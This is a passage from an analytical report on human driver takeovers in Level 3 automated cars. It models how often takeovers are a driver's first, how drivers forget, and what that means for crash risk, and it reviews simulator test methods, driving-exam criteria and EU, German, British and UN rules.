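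- **Level 2 disengagements.** In *An Analysis of Driver-Initiated Takeovers during Assisted Driving* (2024), most takeovers at low levels of automation are the driver's own decision, for example to correct a mistake or because they would prefer to drive differently. Drivers then often hand control straight back. A Level 3 driver who is watching a film makes no such corrections.

Without a measured rate, the best a carmaker can do is calculate what learning would be worth at several plausible rates.

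### The share of takeovers that are first encounters

Suppose each driver meets urgent takeovers at random, at a constant average rate of *λ* a year, and uses the car for *T* years. Each driver will have *λT* urgent takeovers on average. The chance of having none is exp(−*λT*), so the chance of having at least one is 1 − exp(−*λT*).

Every driver who has at least one urgent takeover has exactly one first takeover. Across a large fleet, the average number of first takeovers per driver is therefore also 1 − exp(−*λT*). Dividing this by the average number of all urgent takeovers gives the share that are first encounters:

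(1 − exp(−*λT*)) / (*λT*)

If drivers average 0.1 urgent takeovers each, about one driver in ten ever has one, and 95 percent of the takeovers are first encounters. If they average one each, the share is 63 percent, because some drivers have two or three and others have none. If they average five each, the share is 20 percent.

Most simulator experiments are far from the first case. When researchers give everyone four urgent takeovers, only a quarter are first encounters.

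### Adding forgetting

The formula treats a driver who had an urgent takeover eight years ago as experienced, but drivers may forget what they learned. If the benefit lasts for a period *w*, it is more useful to count near-first takeovers, those by drivers who have had no other urgent takeover in the preceding period *w*. For drivers who have been using the car for longer than *w*, the probability that a takeover is near-first is exp(−*λw*).

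| Urgent takeovers per year | None in the previous three months | None in the previous year |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 98% | 90% |
| 0.5 | 88% | 61% |
| 4 | 37% | 2% |
| 12 | 5% | almost 0% |

A driver who has an urgent takeover every two years on average will have about five in ten years, so only 20 percent will be first encounters. But if the benefit of each takeover lasts three months, 88 percent will happen when the driver is almost as unpractised as the first time. Drivers would need an urgent takeover at least every four months or so to still be in practice for most of them, and a car that required urgent takeovers that often should not be on sale.

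A sharp cutoff after three months is unrealistic, because people forget gradually. With the exponential retention curve from the section on forgetting, and assuming that every takeover restores the full gain, the average share of the gain left when the next takeover comes is

*λτ* / (1 + *λτ*).

At 0.5 urgent takeovers a year, this is 11 percent if the time constant *τ* is three months and 27 percent if it is nine months. So even without the cutoff, drivers who take over urgently every two years still keep little of what they learn each time.

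The share of first encounters depends only on the product *λT*, so it is the same for one takeover a year over five years as for one every two years over ten. But drivers forget, and the driver with longer gaps remembers less at each takeover. A safety case that reports only the expected number of takeovers per driver omits this difference.

### Crashes per takeover and crashes per driver

To see how first encounters affect safety, suppose that drivers crash in 4 percent of first takeovers and 2 percent of later ones. These figures are illustrative, since nobody has measured either on the road. Ignoring forgetting for now, the expected number of crashes per driver is

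0.02 × *λT* + 0.02 × (1 − exp(−*λT*)).

The first term is the 2 percent risk that every takeover carries, and the second is the extra risk of the first.

| Urgent takeovers per driver | Crashes per takeover | Crashes per driver | Crashes per driver if nobody learned | Crashes prevented by learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 3.9% | 0.0039 | 0.0040 | 2% |
| 1 | 3.3% | 0.033 | 0.040 | 18% |
| 5 | 2.4% | 0.12 | 0.20 | 40% |

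When takeovers are rare, each one is more dangerous because almost every driver is a beginner, but the total risk per driver is much lower. Drivers who average 0.1 urgent takeovers have about 0.004 crashes each, while those who average five have 0.12, or 31 times as many. Both terms of the formula grow with *λT*, so a higher rate of urgent takeovers always means more crashes per driver, however much people learn from them.

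If a regulator compared the two cars by crashes per takeover, the car that needs takeovers 50 times as often would look safer, with 2.4 percent of its takeovers ending in a crash against 3.9 percent for the other. Crashes per driver, or per hour of automated driving, would rank them correctly.

So a carmaker should never make urgent takeovers more frequent to keep drivers in practice. Halving them from 0.1 to 0.05 per driver raises the crash probability per takeover from 3.90 to 3.95 percent but reduces crashes per driver by 49 percent. If drivers have five takeovers each, halving the number reduces crashes by only 43 percent, because drivers lose some useful experience. That is still a larger reduction than learning from all five takeovers provides.

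Forgetting reduces the value of learning further. In the example of one urgent takeover every two years for ten years, if the benefit of learning lasts only three months, the crash probability per takeover is 3.8 percent instead of 2.4 percent. Crashes per driver rise from 0.12 to 0.19, and learning prevents 6 percent of crashes instead of 40 percent. If drivers forget gradually, learning prevents 6 to 14 percent of crashes once they have used the car for some time.

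The assumed crash risks of 4 and 2 percent are the weakest part of the calculation. Gold's crash model barely supports a lower risk with practice, and the comparison based on Hergeth's experiment showed no gain in the safety margin. If practice makes drivers faster but no safer, learning prevents no crashes, however often takeovers occur. If the extra risk of a first takeover is larger than assumed, learning prevents a larger share of crashes, but only up to a limit. Even if drivers never crashed again after their first takeover, learning on the road could prevent at most 5 percent of crashes at 0.1 takeovers per driver, because the other 95 percent happen at a driver's first takeover. This limit is the most reliable conclusion from the calculation because it doesn't depend on any crash probability.

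### Training before the first urgent takeover

Training is more promising than learning on the road because it can also help with the first takeover. If a course prepared drivers as well as a real urgent takeover does, and they never forgot what they learned, the crash probability would be 2 percent from the start. At 0.1 takeovers per driver, this would prevent 49 percent of crashes.

Drivers do forget, however, and with rare takeovers they have a long time to do it. The 0.1 takeovers could be spread over one year of use or over ten:

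| | Crashes prevented if *τ* = 3 months | Crashes prevented if *τ* = 9 months |
|---|---|---|
| One course, one year of use | 12% | 27% |
| One course, ten years of use | 1% | 4% |
| A refresher every three months | 31% | 41% |

A single course at the dealership therefore has some benefit during the first year but almost none over the life of the car. Refreshers would preserve most of the benefit, but only if each one restored the full gain, and drivers would have to do 40 of them in ten years to prepare for an event that nine out of ten drivers will never experience. In a fleet of 100,000 drivers, the refreshers would prevent about 120 to 160 of 390 crashes.

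### When some drivers have most of the takeovers

The formula assumes that all drivers face urgent takeovers at the same rate, but a commuter who spends two hours a day on the motorway will have many more than someone who uses the system only on holiday.

Statisticians often describe such differences with a gamma distribution, which has a mean and a shape parameter *k*. The smaller *k* is, the more the drivers differ. If *m* is the average number of urgent takeovers per driver, the share of first encounters becomes

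(1 − (1 + *m*/*k*)⁻ᵏ) / *m*.

With a shape of 0.5, the heaviest tenth of users account for 44 percent of takeovers and the lightest half for only 7 percent. If drivers average one takeover each, this unequal use lowers the share of takeovers that are a driver's first from 63 to 42 percent. If they average 0.1, it lowers the share only from 95 to 87 percent, because even most heavy users never have a second takeover.

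Differences between drivers therefore make learning more valuable for the fleet as a whole, but they don't make light users safer. When a light user has an urgent takeover, it is almost certainly their first. A carmaker that tested only enthusiastic early customers would overestimate how much takeover experience its other customers will have.

How long people keep their cars also affects how many urgent takeovers are a driver's first. Suppose a car averages five urgent takeovers in its lifetime. With one owner, 20 percent of them are first encounters. With five successive owners who average one each, the share is 63 percent. If 50 people rent a car that averages one urgent takeover across all their rentals, the share is 99 percent. Now that BMW and Mercedes have stopped selling their systems, more of these cars will pass to second owners, who may never have had the dealer's explanation that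 came with a new car.

While a fleet is growing, many of its drivers are beginners. If the number of users doubles every year and each has 0.5 urgent takeovers a year, 58 percent of all urgent takeovers will be the driver's first for as long as the growth continues. Volkswagen, Changan and their competitors would have many such beginners if Level 3 sells well after 2027.

### When takeovers come in clusters

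The formula also assumes that one takeover doesn't make another more likely, but a sensor fault, a snowstorm or a badly marked stretch of motorway could trigger several within an hour. If urgent takeovers always came in pairs, drivers who averaged 0.1 takeovers would average 0.05 pairs, and only 49 percent of takeovers would be first encounters, instead of 95 percent.

This apparently large improvement comes from the second takeover in each pair, when the driver would probably most expect a request, as in experiments with frequent requests. The first takeover would be just as dangerous as before. After a fault that is likely to recur, it would be safer for the car to keep the automation off than to rely on the driver being more alert.

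### Counting routine takeovers

Commuters may have hundreds of routine takeovers before their first urgent one. If routine takeovers prepared drivers as well as urgent ones do, hardly any driver would face an urgent takeover without practice, and at 0.1 urgent takeovers per driver, almost half of the crashes would disappear. If only a quarter of the benefit transferred, the crash probability in a first urgent takeover would be 3.5 percent instead of 4. But nobody has measured this transfer, so a cautious calculation should assume there is none.

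Routine takeovers could matter more because of their own crash risk. If a driver makes 440 a year and one in 100,000 ends in a crash, they would cause 0.0044 crashes per driver a year. That is slightly more than the 0.0039 from urgent takeovers if drivers have 0.1 of those a year. Nobody knows whether the true rate for routine takeovers is higher or lower, and no simulator experiment is large enough to find out. Drivers can learn most easily in routine takeovers, because they make them often enough to stay fluent. If practice prevents crashes at all, it may prevent more in routine takeovers, such as those at motorway exits, than in urgent ones.

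### Comparing learning with a longer time budget

A longer time budget helps every driver, including a beginner who has forgotten the training. If it cut the crash probability by a quarter, from 4 to 3 percent at the first takeover and from 2 to 1.5 percent at later ones, it would prevent 25 percent of crashes however often takeovers occurred. Learning on the road prevents that many only if drivers average more than about 1.6 urgent takeovers each, and forgetting would raise that threshold.

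The size of this effect is also an assumption. Gold found no significant effect of time budget on crashes, but tested only a narrow range of budgets. Researchers can test a wider range on a track. One of the L3Pilot studies listed by Pipkorn compared takeover requests 9 and 18 seconds before a collision.

More warning can also reduce the number of urgent takeovers. If better sensors let the car detect a blocked lane 20 seconds ahead instead of six, the takeover becomes almost routine, and *λ* falls. But a car can't give more warning of a hazard it hasn't detected, or of a failure that happens without any sign. The takeovers that remain urgent may therefore be the least predictable ones, with a crash probability above 4 percent.

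## Testing drivers and setting requirements

Measuring the crash risks instead of assuming them requires putting drivers through urgent takeovers and deciding what counts as good enough. A carmaker would do this to learn whether its system is safe with ordinary drivers, and a licensing authority would do it to learn whether a particular driver is ready. They need different tests because a carmaker can give several hundred people one takeover each, while an examiner needs several takeovers to judge a single candidate.

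### The PADA-AD test

Most researchers invent their own takeover scenarios, which makes results hard to compare. Schömig, Wiedemann and colleagues (2022), in *PADA-AD Test*, describe a standard procedure that they developed for the German car industry's research association. PADA stands for perception, awareness, decision and action, and AD for automated driving. The test takes place in a driving simulator:

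1. Participants get used to the simulator in a manual drive of five to ten minutes. The experimenter explains the Level 3 system and tells them that it may ask them to take over, and that they will sometimes have to change lanes.
2. The car drives itself along a three-lane highway at 100 km/h for about 45 seconds. Meanwhile, participants search a display low in the center console for the one circle that is slightly larger than the rest.
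3. The takeover request comes. At the same moment, four striped beacons appear across the lane 221 meters ahead, which gives a time budget of eight seconds. In some scenarios, a faster car also appears in the mirrors.
4. Participants take over, deal with the situation and drive manually to the end of the two-kilometer section. They rate how critical the situation was from 0 to 10, and the next section begins.

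The full course has 12 sections and takes about 15 minutes. In eight sections, the beacons block the driver's lane. Four of these require one lane change and four require two, and the faster car is in the way in two of each. When the driver has to cross one lane, that car starts 20 meters behind and is 13 km/h faster, so it draws level after about 5.5 seconds. A driver who kept going at 100 km/h would find the lane occupied shortly before reaching the beacons, and would have to brake to let the car pass. The other four sections require no lane change, to identify drivers who swerve at every request.

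The researchers time the driver's first look at the road, first look in a mirror, first touch of the wheel, and first braking or steering. To assess takeover quality, they record peak acceleration, the shortest time to collision, weaving in the ten seconds after the obstacle, and collisions. They count a time to collision below one second as a near-collision.

Schömig and colleagues developed and validated the test in five simulator experiments with 6 to 30 participants each. They checked whether it could detect differences between designs, and it did. People responded later to a soft chime than to an urgent tone. As intended, a flashing light in the door mirror made takeovers faster only when a car was approaching from behind, but it did not improve their quality. With a time budget of 5.5 seconds instead of 8, drivers acted before they could have fully understood the scene and collided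 with the obstacle more often, so the researchers chose 8 seconds.

None of these experiments compared drivers' results with their takeovers on a real road. Schömig and colleagues intend the test for developing a system, not for its final approval. They consider ten people per design a reasonable minimum, but that is far too few to show that crashes are rare. If none of ten drivers crashed, the true crash rate could still be as high as 26 percent.

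### What an announced test can reveal

Participants in the PADA-AD test know that takeover requests will come, and they get one about every 72 seconds. In the first pilot study, learning and expectation had such strong effects that the researchers cut the course from 15 scenarios to 12 and added variety. The variety makes the right response harder to predict, but participants can still predict that a request will come.

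The scoring also hides the first encounter because it averages most measures over the eight sections with a blocked lane. If the first request comes in one of the other four sections, the average excludes it.

The procedure can be adapted to resemble a first encounter more closely. Schömig and colleagues allow longer and less regular automated stretches, fewer scenarios and no practice takeover. They also recommend starting with a car approaching from behind if the first contact should be the worst case. A carmaker could run only that scenario, after half an hour of uneventful driving.

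A licensing authority can't easily surprise candidates with a takeover request, because they know they are taking a test. An announced test can still identify people who don't know what to do, since someone who steers into an occupied lane when expecting a request is unlikely to do better when surprised by one. But passing is weaker evidence that a driver would handle an unexpected request, as Landman's experiment with unexpected aircraft stalls suggests.

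Chance also affects the result when testing one person. A driver who would fail one urgent takeover in five has an 80 percent chance of passing a test with a single takeover and, if the results are independent, a 17 percent chance of passing eight in a row. More takeovers make the result more reliable, but they also give the driver practice, so the later ones show how well the driver learns rather than how ready they were at the start.

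### What driving assessors look for

An examiner also needs to know what good performance looks like. In November 2024, Bazilinskyy and colleagues asked eight people who train examiners for the Dutch licensing authority to use a simulated lane-keeping system in real traffic jams. The participants sat in the left rear seat of a Renault Espace, behind a partition, with a dummy steering wheel and pedals. A screen showed them the road ahead while a professional driver drove the car. The sessions averaged 73 minutes. In total, the participants received 84 takeover requests and took over another 43 times without a request.

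The assessors said what they were thinking throughout. The researchers gave the transcripts to a language model, which grouped the comments into five themes. From these, they proposed what an examiner should look for:

| Theme | What a candidate should do |
|---|---|
| Looking around at once | check the road ahead, mirrors and blind spots before using the controls |
| Understanding the cause | find the reason for the request, or at least look for it |
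| Keeping traffic flowing | take over without a request when the car's driving disturbs other people |
| Supervising throughout | show continued attention, which supports the other four |
| Handling the controls and knowing the mode | operate the buttons reliably and check which mode the car is in |

The first and last items are the easiest to defend because they address errors seen in other studies. Drivers in Nottingham rarely checked their mirrors, and some in Gothenburg didn't realize they were driving manually. But a full check before touching the controls, like the full version of CHAT, suits only routine takeovers.

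The fourth theme conflicts with the purpose of Level 3. The experimenters had told the assessors that they didn't need to watch the road, yet most kept doing so, and one attributed this to his profession. Bazilinskyy and colleagues accept that ordinary drivers would be less attentive, but argue that an exam should require the expert standard. They compare this with aviation, where pilots have to master manual flight before they train on advanced autopilots. Requiring drivers to supervise well is reasonable if they will also use Level 2. But a Level 3 test based on this standard would examine candidates while they are watching the road, when taking over is easiest. A Dutch driving exam also lasts only about 30 minutes, so it can't show how someone takes over after an hour of reading.

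The study is more useful for suggesting exam criteria than for justifying them. All eight participants were experts with the same employer, and none of them could steer or brake the car, so the researchers could not judge how well they drove after a takeover. Some of the themes may also come from the method. Experimenters triggered some requests at random, which would make most people wonder about the cause, and one experimenter asked an assessor where he looked during a takeover. Analyses of the transcripts with three other language models produced similar themes, but this agreement can't correct for what the experimenters did or asked.

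### What the rules require today

United Nations Regulation 157 mainly sets requirements for the car. The car has to give takeover requests in good time and check that somebody can respond to them. It must request a takeover if the driver leaves the seat for more than a second or unfastens the seat belt. It must also detect at least two signs that the driver is available, such as blinking or a deliberate head movement, in any 30-second period. Otherwise it must warn the driver and, if the driver doesn't react, request a takeover within 15 seconds of the warning.

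The request must combine a visual signal with sound or vibration, and include a picture of hands on a steering wheel. If a driver only takes hold of the wheel, the automation stays on unless the car confirms that they are attentive, for example because they are looking at the road or the mirrors. These rules help people who have never had a request before. Another rule makes drivers' knowledge more important. After a takeover, the car must not switch automatically to a system that keeps steering or controlling speed, but two of the Gothenburg drivers expected it to.

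If the driver doesn't respond, the car switches on its hazard lights and slows to a stop, normally braking at no more than 4 m/s². It stops in its lane unless it can move to a safer place. The driver can't use the automation again until they restart the car.

The regulation also allows the automation to start only if the driver is available and wearing a seat belt, the system has passed its self-check, and the road and weather are suitable. These conditions do not include proof that the driver has had any instruction, so a manufacturer that requires a tutorial before first activation is adding its own condition.

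Licensing law in the EU is starting to cover takeovers. *Directive (EU) 2025/2205* (2025) requires theory tests to include questions about where automated systems work, the possibility of takeover requests and the driver's remaining duties. In the practical test, examiners must consider whether candidates use automated systems properly. The European Commission (2025) describes this as testing both knowledge and skills, but car drivers do not have to perform a takeover, and even an emergency stop is optional. The directive does allow simulators for testing how candidates respond to hazards, and a country could use these to test urgent takeovers safely.

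Two sections of Germany's Road Traffic Act set out how drivers must behave. According to the text published by Haufe, drivers may turn away from the traffic and the controls but must stay alert enough to meet their duty to take over at any time. A Bundestag document explains that taking over "immediately" means without culpable hesitation, judged case by case. That standard helps decide who is at fault after a crash, but it doesn't give instructors a target time in seconds. A 2026 research paper for the Bundestag still cites the same two sections for the rights and duties of Level 3 drivers.

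In Great Britain, a government list determines which cars count as self-driving. The Vehicle Certification Agency's *Automated Lane Keeping Systems (ALKS) and Listing of Self-Driving Vehicles* sets out what the agency reviews first, including evidence that the car obeys British traffic rules. A manufacturer that wants to add the system to cars already on the road through a software update must explain how it will get the owner's consent and tell the owner to inform their insurer. The published points do not include teaching the owner to take over. Parliament passed a broader Automated Vehicles Act in 2024, but the agency was still describing the older listing process in May 2026.

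In the United States, licensing is up to the states. California's 2018 rules on deploying autonomous vehicles required manufacturers to submit a plan for educating customers.

| Rule | Status | Instruction or testing of drivers |
|---|---|---|
| UN Regulation 157 | in force since 22 January 2021, and since 4 January 2023 in the version for speeds up to 130 km/h | not a condition for switching on |
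| EU driving licence directive | in force since 25 November 2025; countries must apply the new tests from 26 November 2029 | theory questions for new applicants |
| German Road Traffic Act, sections 1a and 1b | in force since 21 June 2017 | duties while driving, no course or test |
| British listing under the 2018 act | in operation in May 2026 | not among the published review points |

The United Nations (2020) treaty record gives the first date for Regulation 157, and a Bundestag research paper gives the date for the German sections.

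### Comparing the options

A licence test would reach everyone who learns to drive, including people who will only ever rent or borrow a Level 3 car. Adding theory questions costs little. But the EU's licensing rules already cover more than 250 million drivers, who won't have to retake the test. Someone who passes at 18 may not use Level 3 until they are 35. By then they might still know what a takeover request is, but any skill practised for the exam would probably have faded.

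Compulsory instruction at the point of sale would come at a better time and deal with the actual car. But it would miss the buyer's family, later owners, anyone who rents the car, and owners who get Level 3 through a software update. A rental company could give the instruction at the counter, but customers with a plane to catch are unlikely to listen closely.

These gaps are smaller if the lesson is built into the car. The car could keep Level 3 switched off until the driver has completed a short lesson and a few routine takeovers, and link the result to a personal profile or phone. Renters could then carry their record from one car to the next if manufacturers agreed on a common format. The main objections are that people share profiles and that nobody can safely practice an urgent takeover on a motorway.

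Of these measures, only a recurrent check is meant to counter forgetting. Regulation 157 already requires the car to record the date and cause of each takeover request, so the car could detect when six months have passed since the last one. But the required record does not identify the driver, so in a shared car one person's daily commute could hide another's lack of practice. Its timestamps are also accurate only to within a second, which is too coarse to show whether a driver is getting slower. Regular simulator sessions would be a better check, but they would be expensive for such a rare event.

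The remaining option is to design the car to be safe with an untrained driver. This works for owners, renters and borrowers, and it doesn't wear off. Regulation 157 partly achieves this. At 130 km/h, a car that waits ten seconds for the driver and then brakes at 4 m/s² needs about 520 meters to stop, but the regulation only requires its sensors to detect obstacles 150 meters ahead. If the car first detects an obstacle at that distance, it can't wait for the driver and has to brake by itself. At 5 m/s², it can stop in 130 meters.

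This protection fails when the sensors miss the obstacle or a fault affects the brakes. A car that stops in a live motorway lane also creates a new hazard for the traffic behind. Extra sensors and backup systems add cost to a technology that has already sold poorly. Approval should still start with this protection, because it is the only option that doesn't depend on knowing who is in the driver's seat. An in-car lesson and the theory questions are worth adding, but a manufacturer should get credit for training only if it can show that the benefit lasts and that untrained people can't switch the system on.

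### A worked acceptance check

A regulator could put this into practice with two groups of drivers in a simulator. The first group gets only the information the car would give a renter. Each driver watches a film for 30 minutes while the car drives itself, then has to make one urgent takeover. A sensor fails as the car approaches a blocked lane, so the automation can't brake for the obstacle. The driver has the shortest time budget that the manufacturer's safety case allows. Another car is following, and the next lane is occupied for half of the drivers.

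A driver passes by meeting all of these conditions:

- no collision with the obstacle or another vehicle;
- a time to collision that never falls below one second;
- a look into the next lane before steering into it;
- a steady position within one lane ten seconds after passing the obstacle, or a controlled stop.

The regulator records takeover time but doesn't score it. Some drivers should also face the same hazard while driving manually, to check that an attentive driver can avoid it.

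Suppose the regulator wants to be 95 percent confident that fewer than 5 percent of drivers would fail. The sample then depends on how many failures it allows:

| Failures allowed | Drivers needed |
|---|---|
| 0 | 59 |
| 1 | 93 |
| 4 | 181 |

The smallest sample is a poor choice because it would too often reject a good system. If a system's true failure rate were 1 percent, a test with 59 drivers would have a 45 percent chance of rejecting it, compared with only about 4 percent for a test with 181.

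The second group takes the manufacturer's training and returns after the longest gap the manufacturer allows between refreshers, say six months, without practicing takeovers in the meantime. They take the same test, with a hazard that was not in the training, and only their first takeover counts. If a fifth of them drop out, the manufacturer has to train 227 people to end up with 181.

Suppose 20 of the 181 untrained drivers fail, or 11 percent, and four of the 181 trained drivers do. The system fails with untrained drivers but passes with drivers trained within the past six months. The regulator could approve it on condition that the car keeps Level 3 off for everyone else, including renters without a valid training record. Without the delay between training and testing, the manufacturer could have passed with a course whose benefit lasted only a week.

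The 5 percent threshold is only an example. A regulator should derive it from the number of crashes it will accept and the number of urgent takeovers it expects. If it accepts one crash per 1,000 drivers over a car's life, and drivers average 0.1 urgent takeovers each, no more than 1 percent of takeovers may end in a crash. Showing that the rate is within that limit would take 299 drivers without a single failure, even if every failed test counted as a crash. If drivers averaged one urgent takeover each, it would take about 3,000. If they averaged 0.01, a failure rate of 10 percent would be low enough. Until someone measures how often urgent takeovers happen, a regulator can't tell how many crashes a given threshold would allow.
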